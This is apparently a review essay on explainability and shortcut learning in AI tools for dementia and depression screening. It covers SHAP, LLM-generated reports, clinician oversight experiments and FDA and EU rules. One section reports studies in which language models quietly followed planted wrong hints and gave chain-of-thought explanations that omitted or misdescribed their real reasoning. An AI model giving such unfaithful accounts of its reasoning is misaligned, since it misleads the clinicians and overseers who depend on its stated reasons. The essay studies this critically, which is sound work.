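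The usual remedy is to compare people with others of similar age and education, as Kang and colleagues' fixed rule does. In *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs*, Series and Burns (2025) recommend this over a single cutoff, but they also describe a Hong Kong study that reached the opposite conclusion. In that study, a single cutoff detected 92.2% of people with dementia, while cutoffs adjusted for age and education detected only 35.9%. But the adjusted cutoffs were so strict that they flagged only people in the bottom 2% of their group, so the study doesn't show that the adjustment itself caused the lower detection rate.

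Hearing is harder to adjust for. In *On the Possible Overestimation of Cognitive Decline* (Füllgrabe, 2020), young students with normal hearing did memory tests with speech processed to simulate age-related hearing loss. Their scores fell, although they could still understand the words well. In older people, the link between hearing loss and lower scores may have other causes too. *Hearing loss, hearing aid use, and performance on the Montreal cognitive assessment* (Moradi, Engdahl and colleagues, 2024) studied 5,364 Norwegians aged 70 or over. After adjustment for age, education and health, those with moderate hearing loss scored 21.4 on the MoCA, compared with 23.2 for those with normal hearing.

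The gap remained when Moradi and colleagues left out the four items that depend most on hearing, so mishearing those items can't fully explain it. The review *Dementia and hearing loss* discusses evidence that Alzheimer's disease damages parts of the brain that process sound. If so, poor hearing is partly a sign of the disease, and adjusting for it would remove some useful information as well as a possible shortcut.

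Language and literacy can also lower the scores of people who have no impairment. Kessels, van Bergen and colleagues (2026), in *Validity of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment–Basic (MoCA-B) in a Dutch Memory Clinic*, tested a version of the MoCA designed for people with little schooling or poor literacy. Series and Burns note that practice, the examiner's approach and distractions also affect scores. Volunteers in a long-running study may have taken a test before, while patients are seeing it for the first time. But the Framingham volunteers took the MoCA during a health examination lasting four to five hours, and Muller and colleagues suggest that tiredness or fasting for blood tests may have lowered some scores.

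### Depression in the interviewer's questions

An examiner's words can also reveal the diagnosis. The DAIC-WOZ dataset contains interviews conducted by Ellie, an animated character whose operator chose from 191 set prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the participants' words and another on Ellie's alone. The model trained on Ellie's words predicted depression slightly better, with an F1 of 0.88 compared with 0.85.

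The researchers used a model that gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed group, so they could mark the influential words in each transcript. Most of these words were in the second half, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Participants who said they had been diagnosed with depression got follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now", and the model had learned to recognise these questions. The researchers also trained a different model on each half of Ellie's side of the conversation separately. It reached an F1 of 0.84 with the second half and 0.60 with the first.

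Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found a larger effect in Italian interviews. Models scored an F1 of 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participants' words, even though the depressed and healthy groups were matched for age, gender and education. However, the researchers had tuned each model's settings on the same interviews they used to report these scores. On separate test interviews from DAIC-WOZ, the same type of model scored lower with the interviewer's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68).

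### Tests that find shortcuts

The experiments with silence and interviewers' questions both train a classifier on material that shouldn't contain signs of the illness and measure how well it does. A high score suggests that other classifiers trained on the same dataset may be using shortcuts. Other shortcuts are possible even when the score is low, because accent, age and schooling affect the participant's own speech, which these experiments leave out.

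A second test is to predict the diagnosis with a model that uses only background information, such as age, schooling, the clinic and the type of audio file. In the invented MoCA study, schooling alone would put 160 of the 200 people in the right group, while the MoCA rule gets 117 right. If a screening tool is no more accurate than such a model, its accuracy is poor evidence that it detects illness.

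Technical details of a recording can matter as much as personal details. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* reports that every recording with a low sampling rate came from someone with COVID-19. The organisers had accepted such recordings only early in the study, and had discarded the negative cases from that period because the survey question was unclear. Studying how COVID-19 affects a cough would not reveal this pattern, because it came from how the organisers selected the data.

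The most thorough test for shortcuts also concerns COVID-19. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in Britain, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. A neural network detected infection with an AUC of 0.846. But most people had taken a test because they had symptoms, so symptoms and infection were much more closely linked in the study than in the general population. The researchers therefore tested the network on a group in which infected and uninfected people had the same mix of ages, genders and reported symptoms, and the AUC fell to 0.619.

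Matching only removes differences that researchers have measured, and Coppock and colleagues suspect that unmeasured ones explain part of the performance that remained. Matching can also remove real effects of the disease, since COVID-19 does cause coughing. The matched result therefore shows only whether the sound reveals anything that people couldn't report. In a test group resembling the general population, a model given only symptoms, age and gender had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for audio alone and 0.787 for both together.

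Developers can also test a classifier at a site that supplied no training data. If researchers recruited the held-out test group in the same way as the training group, it will contain the same shortcuts and won't expose them. A new site exposes a shortcut only if the pattern behind it is absent there. A rule that relies on schooling, for example, will pass if patients at the new site are also less educated than volunteers. A poor result is also ambiguous. The depression classifiers that did no better than guessing in a new setting may have relied on shortcuts, or depression may look different in a family argument than in a clinical interview.

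### When reading the model is enough

Reading a model can reveal a shortcut when the reader knows something that contradicts the pattern. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and anyone can see that an interviewer's question is not a symptom. Knowing how the data were collected also helps.

A reader is unlikely to notice a shortcut that looks like a symptom, as slow drawing does in the clock test. Finding one requires comparing similar people or testing the background variables alone. These tests are as necessary for a nine-item score as for a neural network. An auditor with only the model can't run them, because they require the participants' background data and, for speech, the original recordings.

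Readable models are easier to investigate once a test has found a problem. With a nine-item score, a researcher can compare patients and volunteers of the same age and schooling on each item, and drop or reweight the items that no longer separate them. The researcher would then need to test the new score on other people, since the remaining items may depend on schooling too.

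## Whether explanations give the real reasons and sound clinical ones

Readers of an explanation attached to a black-box model have two separate things to check. The explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the model's output, and the reasoning is clinically valid if those factors are good grounds for suspecting the condition.

An explanation can give a model's real reasons without giving sound clinical ones, or the other way round. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma accurately described what the model had learned, but using it to decide who needs a hospital bed would have been dangerous. An explanation that cites poor recall gives a sound reason to suspect dementia, but not the real reason for the model's output if the network had responded to an older-sounding voice.

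A fixed rule is its own explanation, so only the clinical question remains. With SHAP or a written report, both questions are open.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP reveals a patient's features one at a time, records how much the model's output changes at each step, and averages the changes over every possible order. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

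Here $N$ is the full set of $d$ features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output given only those features. The bracket is the change in that average when feature $i$ is also revealed. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Take an invented tool with two inputs, words recalled and animals named. Its average output is a 20% risk. For one patient, revealing the recall score alone raises this to 50%, revealing the animal count alone raises it to 30%, and revealing both raises it to 80%. There are only two orders to average:

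| Order | Change from recall | Change from animals |
|---|---|---|
| Recall first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Animals first | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 40 | 20 |

The two SHAP values add up to 60 points, the gap between this patient's 80% and the average of 20%. But a clinician could easily take "recall: 40 points" to mean that a low recall score adds 40 points on its own. It adds 30, and a low animals score adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when both scores are low, and SHAP splits them equally between the two.

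### Why the same prediction can have several explanations

A SHAP value depends on whom the patient is compared with. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the simple form that one version of SHAP takes when the model is a weighted sum:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

A feature contributes $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ to the score, where $\beta_i$ is the model's weight for the feature, $x_i$ is the patient's value, and $\mu_i$ is the average in the comparison group. Suppose a risk score starts at 20 and loses two points for every word recalled after ten minutes. A woman who recalls four words scores 12. Compared with volunteers who average seven words, her recall adds 6 points of risk. Compared with memory-clinic patients who average three, it subtracts 2. Some software uses zero as the baseline, which makes her four words subtract 8 points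 and look reassuring. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive results like this because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the same woman also recalls four words after 30 minutes, when the volunteers again average seven. The risk score does not use this second count. Interventional SHAP, one version of the method, changes each input separately, so it assigns all 6 points to the ten-minute count and none to the 30-minute count.

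The conditional version instead takes into account what each feature implies about the others. If the two counts have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, someone who recalls four words after 30 minutes probably recalled about 4.3 after ten. Knowing only the later count therefore raises the expected score from 6 to 11.4. Averaging over the two orders gives 3.3 points to the ten-minute count and 2.7 to the 30-minute count, even though the model never uses the 30-minute count.

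Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model. They argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. A scientist looking for genes linked to a drug's effect may want credit to spread across related genes, while a person refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model used. A patient flagged by a screening model also needs to know what the model used.

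But the interventional version has a weakness too, because it feeds the model combinations of values that can't occur. Kang and colleagues' classifier receives both the number of words recalled and the same number adjusted for age and education. Changing one without the other describes a person who recalled, for example, both four words and ten words on the same trial. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems.

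SHAP is one of many methods that divide a prediction among its input features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method depends on assumptions, which researchers should publish alongside the results.

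### What high SHAP values for recall establish

Delayed recall ranked first in their SHAP analysis, and Kang and colleagues concluded from this that their scores capture "genuine cognitive constructs rather than statistical shortcuts". They don't report which comparison group or version of SHAP they used.

The ranking does show that the classifier relied heavily on the recall columns and hardly at all on sentence repetition. If schooling or some irrelevant column had dominated, the ranking would probably have shown this.

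The SHAP ranking can't show that the recall columns measure memory. If the software had credited everyone with two extra words, each person's count and the average would both have risen by two, so the SHAP values for a weighted sum would be exactly the same. If low counts partly reflected poor hearing, SHAP would still attribute their effect to "recall", so the ranking can't reveal a shortcut that works through the recall score.

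The labels are another reason for caution, because the assessment sessions included these same recall tests. If the assessors took the recall scores into account, recall would rank highest because the classifier had learned how they decide.

Clinical cutoffs that adjust for education require a higher score from people with more schooling, so at the same score, more schooling should raise suspicion. In Kang and colleagues' analysis, more schooling lowered the predicted risk, which they wrongly describe as consistent with those cutoffs.

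Kang and colleagues also suggest that education protects people against dementia, which could justify the direction of the effect. But the classifier may be counting limited schooling twice, once directly and once through the lower scores it causes. An auditor can't tell from the SHAP plot which explanation is right, but can use the plot to decide what to investigate.

### A second opinion in place of an explanation

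In Kang and colleagues' system, another language-model agent also writes a report on the person's memory, executive function, attention and language, using the scores, the age and education adjustments and a guide to the tests. Because the report and the prediction use the same evidence, Kang and colleagues regard the result as a transparent, auditable judgement.

However, the printed instructions and example input don't include the classifier's output. The agent therefore assesses the scores separately, with no information about how the classifier reached its result, and can reach a different one.

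The printed examples show how confusing this could become. In one report, all four abilities are normal but the person's risk is "moderate". Another example starts with the scores of a 75-year-old man with six years of schooling. His delayed recall is within one standard deviation of the norm on both trials, and his spoken MoCA items total 10 out of 13, above his cutoff of 7.8, so the fixed rule would clear him. Yet the report that Kang and colleagues present as his describes moderate memory impairment and a high risk of Alzheimer's disease. Almost all its scores differ from his, so it probably belongs to someone else, which a reader can notice only because the report includes the scores.

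Fluent reports can also hide bad inputs. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the real treatments in clinical trial summaries with invented words or even toxic substances, then gave the summaries to leading language models. The models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and gave confident answers. Similarly, if a transcription error turned eight recalled words into two, a language model might well describe the low score as a typical sign of early Alzheimer's disease.

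### Seventy reports rated by two physicians

Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight*, did ask physicians to judge such reports. Their screening network combines learned representations of the transcript and the sound with the speaker's age group. It uses recordings of up to 30 seconds to classify speakers as healthy or as having mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, with an AUC of 0.868 and an F1 of 0.721.

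SHAP first scores each word of the transcript. A language model then interprets those scores and a separate list of language features, such as clause length, and combines the two interpretations into a summary of the most important points. For one healthy speaker, SHAP highlighted "curtains" and "apron", and the resulting report presented them as evidence of a rich vocabulary.

Two primary care physicians rated the reports on 70 English speakers without seeing the network's label, the diagnosis or each other's ratings. Haghbin and colleagues report 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

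$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The paper describes the result in one place as agreement between the physicians and in another as agreement between the physicians and the reports. If the result compares two sets of yes-or-no ratings, $p_e$ works out to about 0.87. That happens when each physician gives the same answer for about 93% of the reports, so they presumably approved nearly all of them.

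All 70 reports in Haghbin and colleagues' study were about people whom the network had classified correctly, so the study can't show what happens when the label is wrong. An explanation is most valuable in those cases, because a weak reason might alert the clinician. But an explanation could also make a wrong label more convincing. The language model was given the network's label at every stage, so it may have selected evidence to support that label.

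It didn't test faithfulness either. A physician can confirm that a speaker used vague words, but not that those words changed the network's output. The separate language features were not inputs to the network. Sound and age were, but the reports leave them out. If the network had flagged an 85-year-old woman mainly because of her age group, her report would still have discussed her vocabulary.

A more demanding study would include the network's mistakes. It would also have the language model write two reports on the same transcript, one for the real label and one for the opposite label. If physicians approved both, their approval would be poor evidence that either report was right.

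### Whether language models' stated reasons drive their answers

Some tools use one language model to produce both the label and the reasons for it. The model writes out its steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers that used this technique. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 relied on the written steps to explain the model.

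Barez and colleagues think that in a faithful chain of thought, the answer must depend on each step and no important cause can be missing. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but acknowledge that faithfulness doesn't require this, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would itself look bad.

Written steps can fail these conditions even on simple sums. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, added 36 and 59. Researchers found that the network combined a rough estimate and memorised patterns with more exact calculation. When they prompted the model to explain its answer, it generated a description of the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

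*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint that gave a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. Similarly, a referral letter that mentions suspected dementia could sway a screening tool's result without appearing among the stated reasons.

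Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. Any short account of a huge calculation must omit things, and in some of their tests, models with more room to write mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but a clinician would still want to know about the hint more than anything else in the explanation. Extra space also can't explain why Claude was the most open of the three, since Afolabi and colleagues limited its answers to 300 tokens (a few hundred words at most).

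Other researchers delete the evidence a model cites and check whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues found that the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. In a similar test of six models on 150 questions, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found that 23.3% of the cited medical concepts affected the answer. The figure was 21.2% when the model's original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong.

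These results are weaker than they look, because a sign can be a real reason for a diagnosis even if deleting it changes nothing. If a patient has three classic signs of a disease, a good doctor would reach the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing. The test also gives higher scores to unstable answers. A program that picked one of five options at random would change its answer after 80% of deletions, and would appear far more faithful than any of the six models. Models are often less certain of their wrong answers, which may be why those answers scored higher.

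Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed facts in the questions they gave to models. In one example, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", and the model still wrote about the acute kind. Across 11 open models, for 72.9% of such edits, the answer stayed the same and the written reasoning never mentioned the new fact.

Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was often reasonable. But reasoning about the wrong illness is still a misreading of the question. Most of these models were small, and the rate varied from 26% to 96%, so the result may not apply to the best current models.

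*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that checking whether stated reasons are correct and complete can't establish faithfulness. Testers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes. If a screening tool cites repeated animal names as its reason for a flag, they could delete the repeats from the transcript and run the tool again. They should also change details the explanation doesn't mention, such as the speaker's age.

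### What a clinician does with a low score

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can account for a model's output only in terms of its inputs. A weighted sum takes a fixed list of numbers and always gives the same total for the same list. A clinician still needs to explain a low total. In *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, Norbury, Fairs and colleagues describe psychiatric diagnosis as "inference to the best explanation", which draws on patients' reports, clinicians' observations and information from relatives.

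Several causes could produce the same low recall score, and each suggests different questions:

| Possible cause | What a clinician would want to know |
|---|---|
| Dementia | Has memory declined over months or years? Are bills, medicines or familiar routes now a problem? |
| Depression | Has the person lost interest in things or been sleeping badly? Did that start before the memory trouble? |
| Delirium (sudden confusion, often from an infection or a drug) | Did it begin within hours or days? Does attention come and go? |
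| Hearing loss | Did the person hear the words? Does a louder reading help? |
| Limited schooling | Has the person always found tasks like this hard? |

Mistaking delirium for dementia would be especially harmful, because delirium can need urgent treatment and a memory clinic may have a long waiting list.

A single test also measures how well a person performs now, not whether they have declined. A retired professor whose memory has gone from excellent to average will pass, while someone who has always been poor at word lists may fail. Word lists don't show whether a person can still run a household, which is a large part of the difference between mild cognitive impairment and dementia.

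A good clinician also looks for evidence against the leading suspicion. If Alzheimer's disease seems likely, the clinician might ask a relative what the person was like two years ago. An answer of "exactly the same until last week" should change the clinician's mind.

Software could do some of this. Norbury and colleagues' system estimates individual symptoms from speech and combines them into probabilities of depression and anxiety. A clinician can correct a symptom estimate and see the probabilities change. But the system covers only those two conditions, so it could never identify delirium. Clinicians have limits too, because bias affects what they ask and how they weigh the answers, as Norbury and colleagues point out.

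### A patient whose score is right

A clinic uses Kang and colleagues' fixed rule to screen a hypothetical patient, a 75-year-old woman with six years of schooling. She scores 10 out of 13 on the spoken MoCA, above her cutoff of 7.8. After ten minutes she recalls three of the 16 words, 1.2 standard deviations below the norm for people like her. The rule flags her because her recall is more than one standard deviation below that norm.

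The transcript is accurate, the count is right and the norms suit her. The explanation is that her delayed recall is low for her age and education, which is exactly why the rule flagged her. An explanation generated by a language model might also include the claim that such recall is typical of early Alzheimer's disease, as one of the printed reports does.

Her doctor looks at parts of the word-list test that the system leaves out. She repeated only five words after the third reading and recalled three after 30 minutes, so she lost just two. When the assessor read out the 16 words mixed with 16 others, she recognised 14 and wrongly accepted one. She seems to have kept more of the list than she could recall unaided, which fits poor concentration better than rapid forgetting.

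The doctor then talks to her and her daughter. The trouble began two months ago, after her husband died. She sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends, but she still pays the bills and manages her own medicines. Her hearing is good, her attention is steady and she has not started any new drugs.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much these findings could matter. For simplicity, it assumes that she has only one of the conditions and that the recall score and the other findings are independent once the cause is known.

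| | Early dementia | Depression | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of recall this low | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Probability after the recall score | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Chance of the other findings | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Probability after all the evidence | 22% | 66% | 12% |

Each updated probability is the earlier one multiplied by the chance of the new evidence, then rescaled so that the row adds up to 100%. On the recall score alone, dementia is the most likely cause. After the doctor's questions, depression is three times as likely, although the score and its explanation are as correct as before.

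The flag was still useful, because it brought her to a doctor. A sensible doctor wouldn't rule out dementia at 22%, since depression can accompany or precede it. The doctor treats the depression and arranges another test with different words in a few months. If her mood improves but her recall doesn't, or if her daughter starts finding unpaid bills, dementia becomes more likely again.

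## Whether clinicians catch more errors when they see reasons

The doctor in that example looked beyond the flag, but a busier one might have accepted it. Making a decision auditable protects patients only if someone checks it. People who favour readable models and people who favour post-hoc explanations both expect clinicians to use the reasons for a result to spot errors and override the tool. Two large experiments gave people wrong predictions with and without reasons, and the reasons did not clearly help people catch the mistakes in either experiment. US and European rules nevertheless rely partly on clinicians being able to catch them.

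### From seeing a reason to correcting an error

Suppose that software misses three words a patient recalled, and the tool flags her for poor memory. Before a clinician can correct the result, three things have to happen:

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{looks}) \times P(\text{notices} \mid \text{looks}) \times P(\text{overrides} \mid \text{notices})$$

If half of clinicians open the transcript, 60% of those notice the missing words, and 80% of those who notice change the result, only 24% of these errors are corrected. A readable score makes the mistake easier to notice but doesn't ensure that clinicians open the transcript.

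Reasons can also make a tool more persuasive without helping clinicians spot its errors. Suppose a clinician and a tool initially disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right in 70 of those cases.

| What the clinician sees | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 42 | 18 | 54 |
| Persuasive reasons | 56 | 24 | 62 |
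| Reasons that expose errors | 56 | 9 | 77 |

Persuasive reasons raise accuracy from 54% to 62%, but clinicians also accept six more wrong results than before. An experiment can distinguish persuasive reasons from reasons that help clinicians catch errors only if it includes wrong advice and reports separately how often people accept it.

### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include wrong advice from an AI. The study showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

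Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate.

| Help given | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
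|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have had no effect. Even a 7.2-point gain would have undone only about two thirds of the harm the model caused.

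The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. In one case, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the highlighted areas were plainly irrelevant. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. A sentence such as "this prediction depends on bone density" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test written explanations like this.

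The experiment may also have made errors easier to catch than they would be in a clinic. Half of the predictions came from a biased model, and clinicians who see a tool fail that often have reason to be suspicious. Clinicians get less practice catching a tool's mistakes when it is nearly always right.

### People who could see the whole model

A heat map is a post-hoc explanation, so advocates of interpretable models could reply that clinicians need to see the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a similar claim in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

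Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The simpler version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and a longer version used eight features. All groups saw the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but in the first experiment they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction.

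Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. This experiment also measured how much people changed their minds:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. On ordinary apartments, people gave about the same weight to the two-feature formula as to an eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box "human expert" made no significant difference either.

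The third experiment differed from the earlier ones in several ways, so it can't prove that estimating first was what helped. The fourth is better evidence, because the researchers randomly chose who would see a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

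The apartment-pricing experiments are evidence against the assumption that people will notice a readable model's mistakes just because they are shown the model. But the participants were lay people, who are a poor substitute for doctors. A doctor reading the nine-item clock score knows a lot about memory and clocks, and the score involves less arithmetic than the apartment task.

The researchers themselves did benefit from reading the formula. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms and designed the test apartments to exploit this, which they note would have been harder with a black box. A readable model may therefore be more useful to an auditor with time to look for flaws than to a clinician seeing one patient.

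### Trust, agreement, speed and accuracy

Many studies report that clinicians like explanations or agree with them, but this doesn't show that clinicians catch more errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust and clarity, but it didn't test whether the heat maps improved their decisions.

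Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to see one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't medical experts.

People who say they trust a model more don't always follow it more closely. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-feature black box, but they followed the model's predictions no more closely.

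*Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* measured how often experts agreed with a model's diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. The experts first diagnosed five cases themselves, giving 43 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. They then saw the model's predictions and reasons. They accepted both in 71% of responses and only the prediction in 14%.

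In the other 15%, the experts rejected the prediction, although the researchers had chosen only cases that the model got right. Encouraging clinicians to override a tool therefore risks having them reject correct predictions. The study can't show whether the reasons help experts catch wrong predictions, because it included none.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but the participants saw only correct advice. Anything that made them follow the tool more often would also have made them more accurate, so it is hard to separate accuracy from agreement. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance and recommend testing this.

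The imaging review also describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the model. The gain from seeing those parts wasn't statistically significant. It amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875, if every surgeon read every scan. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order, so even this small gain could have come from practice.

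Decision speed is an ambiguous measure of whether explanations help clinicians. A clinician may decide faster because a good explanation is easy to check, or because a fluent one makes checking seem unnecessary. A slower decision could be a good sign if the clinician spent the extra time listening to the recording.

### Why some reasons are easier to check

Time is one likely cause of the mixed results. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some clinicians need a lot of time to understand a model, and recommends supervised studies that give them an incentive to spend it. The study used simulated patients, and points out that a clinician in a real consultation would also notice signs of distress or unusual responses. Written cases leave out this evidence, which could contradict the tool, so they may underestimate how well clinicians can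 catch errors.

Expertise should help too, but it isn't enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, yet many of the biased predictions still misled them. To use the heat map, they also had to work out what a neural network had done.

The most important difference is probably whether a clinician can check the reason against the patient's answers. A clinician who reads "the patient recalled four words" but hears seven on the recording knows the reason is wrong. A clinician can't check a heat map against an X-ray in the same way.

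If this is right, named features should help clinicians catch measurement errors more than heat maps do. The experiments described here can't confirm this, because none of them let clinicians check a screening tool's word count or clock measurements against the original. The advantage wouldn't extend to shortcuts, because replaying a recording may not reveal them.

Developers could make checking easier by linking each counted word to the moment in the recording when the patient said it. As in the apartment experiments, the clinician could also judge the clock drawing before seeing the software's score, and the software could flag unusual cases, such as a patient who repeated the list well but recalled almost nothing ten minutes later. These warnings would help only with problems the developer had anticipated.

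### The American condition of independent review

US law gives developers a reason to show clinicians the basis of a recommendation. Under an exemption that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces to the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.) To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

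1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A developer can still seek to market a black box as a regulated device, so the fourth condition is not a general duty to explain. Meeting it probably won't exempt most of the tools in this field either, however readable they are. In its current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, the FDA gives the example of software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences, which is a device because it analyses a signal. By the same reasoning, a dementia test that starts from a sound recording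 is a device, even if it only counts words. Software that advises patients or their families directly is also a device. A program that interprets scores typed in by a clinician has a better chance of exemption.

The guidance isn't binding, but it describes what would satisfy the fourth condition. Developers should explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and which of the patient's details were missing. The clinician should also be able to see how the logic applied to this patient. Developers can use machine learning and keep their code secret if they give the clinician enough information. One example in the guidance fails the condition partly because the clinician can't tell which variables most influenced the advice.

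The FDA recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It excludes "time-critical" decisions from the exemption because clinicians wouldn't have time to review the advice. A commentary in the National Law Review warns that this category could cover many health-care settings, though dementia screening is rarely urgent. The FDA also asks developers to avoid information overload, which is consistent with the apartment experiments.

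However, the FDA's condition concerns what the software is intended to enable. The guidance lists information that developers should supply and says some may need to test usability, but it doesn't recommend that all developers show that clinicians catch more errors with that information. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that all developers should show this. Their heat maps gave clinicians less information than the FDA recommends, so the study doesn't prove that a fuller explanation would fail.

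### European duties on transparency and oversight

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret and properly use its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

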